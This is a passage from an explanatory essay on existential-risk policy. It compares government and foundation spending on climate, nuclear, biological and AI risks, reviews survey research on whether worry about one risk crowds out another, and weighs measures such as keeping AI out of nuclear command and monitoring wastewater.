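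The case for some protections depends on caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, which would help civilisation recover but do little for most people alive today. They think governments should fund refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them, but should not impose heavy costs on the public for tiny reductions in existential risk.

### Current spending and competition for attention

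Current spending on each danger is hard to compare because governments don't sort their budgets that way. Climate finance reached about $1.9 trillion worldwide in 2023, though much of that was ordinary investment, such as solar farms and railways. The American nuclear security agency spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Foundations gave a few tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security in the early 2020s. The Biological Weapons Convention had a budget of about $1.4 million a year when Ord wrote *The Precipice*, and Shulman and Thornley cite his proposal to raise it to $80 million.

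One figure cited for AI is $20 million in safety grants from the US National Science Foundation. AI companies spend much more, but some of that work also makes their products more reliable, so how much of it counts as protection against catastrophe is a matter of judgement. These figures cover different years and kinds of spending, but they still make it clear that climate change is much less neglected than the other dangers.

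People often fear that concern about one danger will crowd out concern about another. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry." Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and during the Covid-19 pandemic and found little sign that it had reduced their concern about climate change. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea for AI in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

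These studies measured concern, which can rise for one risk without falling for another. Money and staff are more limited. A foundation with a fixed budget for existential risk has to take each extra dollar for AI from something else, and some people in the field say that funding for the other existential risks has fallen sharply as interest in AI has grown. But the interest in AI may not have caused the fall. For example, the MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear security, decided in 2021 to leave the field after an evaluation found that it was unlikely to reach its main goal. Governments have more freedom than foundations, since they can pay for AI safety by cutting something unrelated to catastrophes.

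### Measures that reduce several dangers

Some measures avoid part of this competition. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This would reduce the chance of an accidental nuclear war and remove one way a faulty or hostile AI could cause a disaster. It would also cost very little, though rivals would find the promise hard to check. Shulman and Thornley also list an agreement not to launch cyberattacks on other countries' nuclear command systems, which becomes more valuable as AI gets better at hacking.

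Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material can reveal a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or a pathogen designed with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps only against deliberate misuse and some careless work, whether or not the customer used AI. Refuges could protect people from both a pandemic and a nuclear winter, but they would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence.

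A measure that reduces several dangers can be a worse choice than one that reduces only AI risk. Suppose AI risk is 10 percent and nuclear risk is 2 percent. A measure that lowers AI risk by 0.5 percentage points and nuclear risk by 0.4 raises the chance of survival by about 0.85 points. A specialised AI project that lowers AI risk by a full point raises it by 0.98, so it is the better choice if the two have the same price.

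Better relations between the United States and China might do more than any of these technical measures, because they would make a war over Taiwan less likely and make it easier for the two governments to agree on limits for AI. But diplomats have tried to improve relations between nuclear powers for decades, with mixed results, and a funder can't assume that more money would bring much more success.
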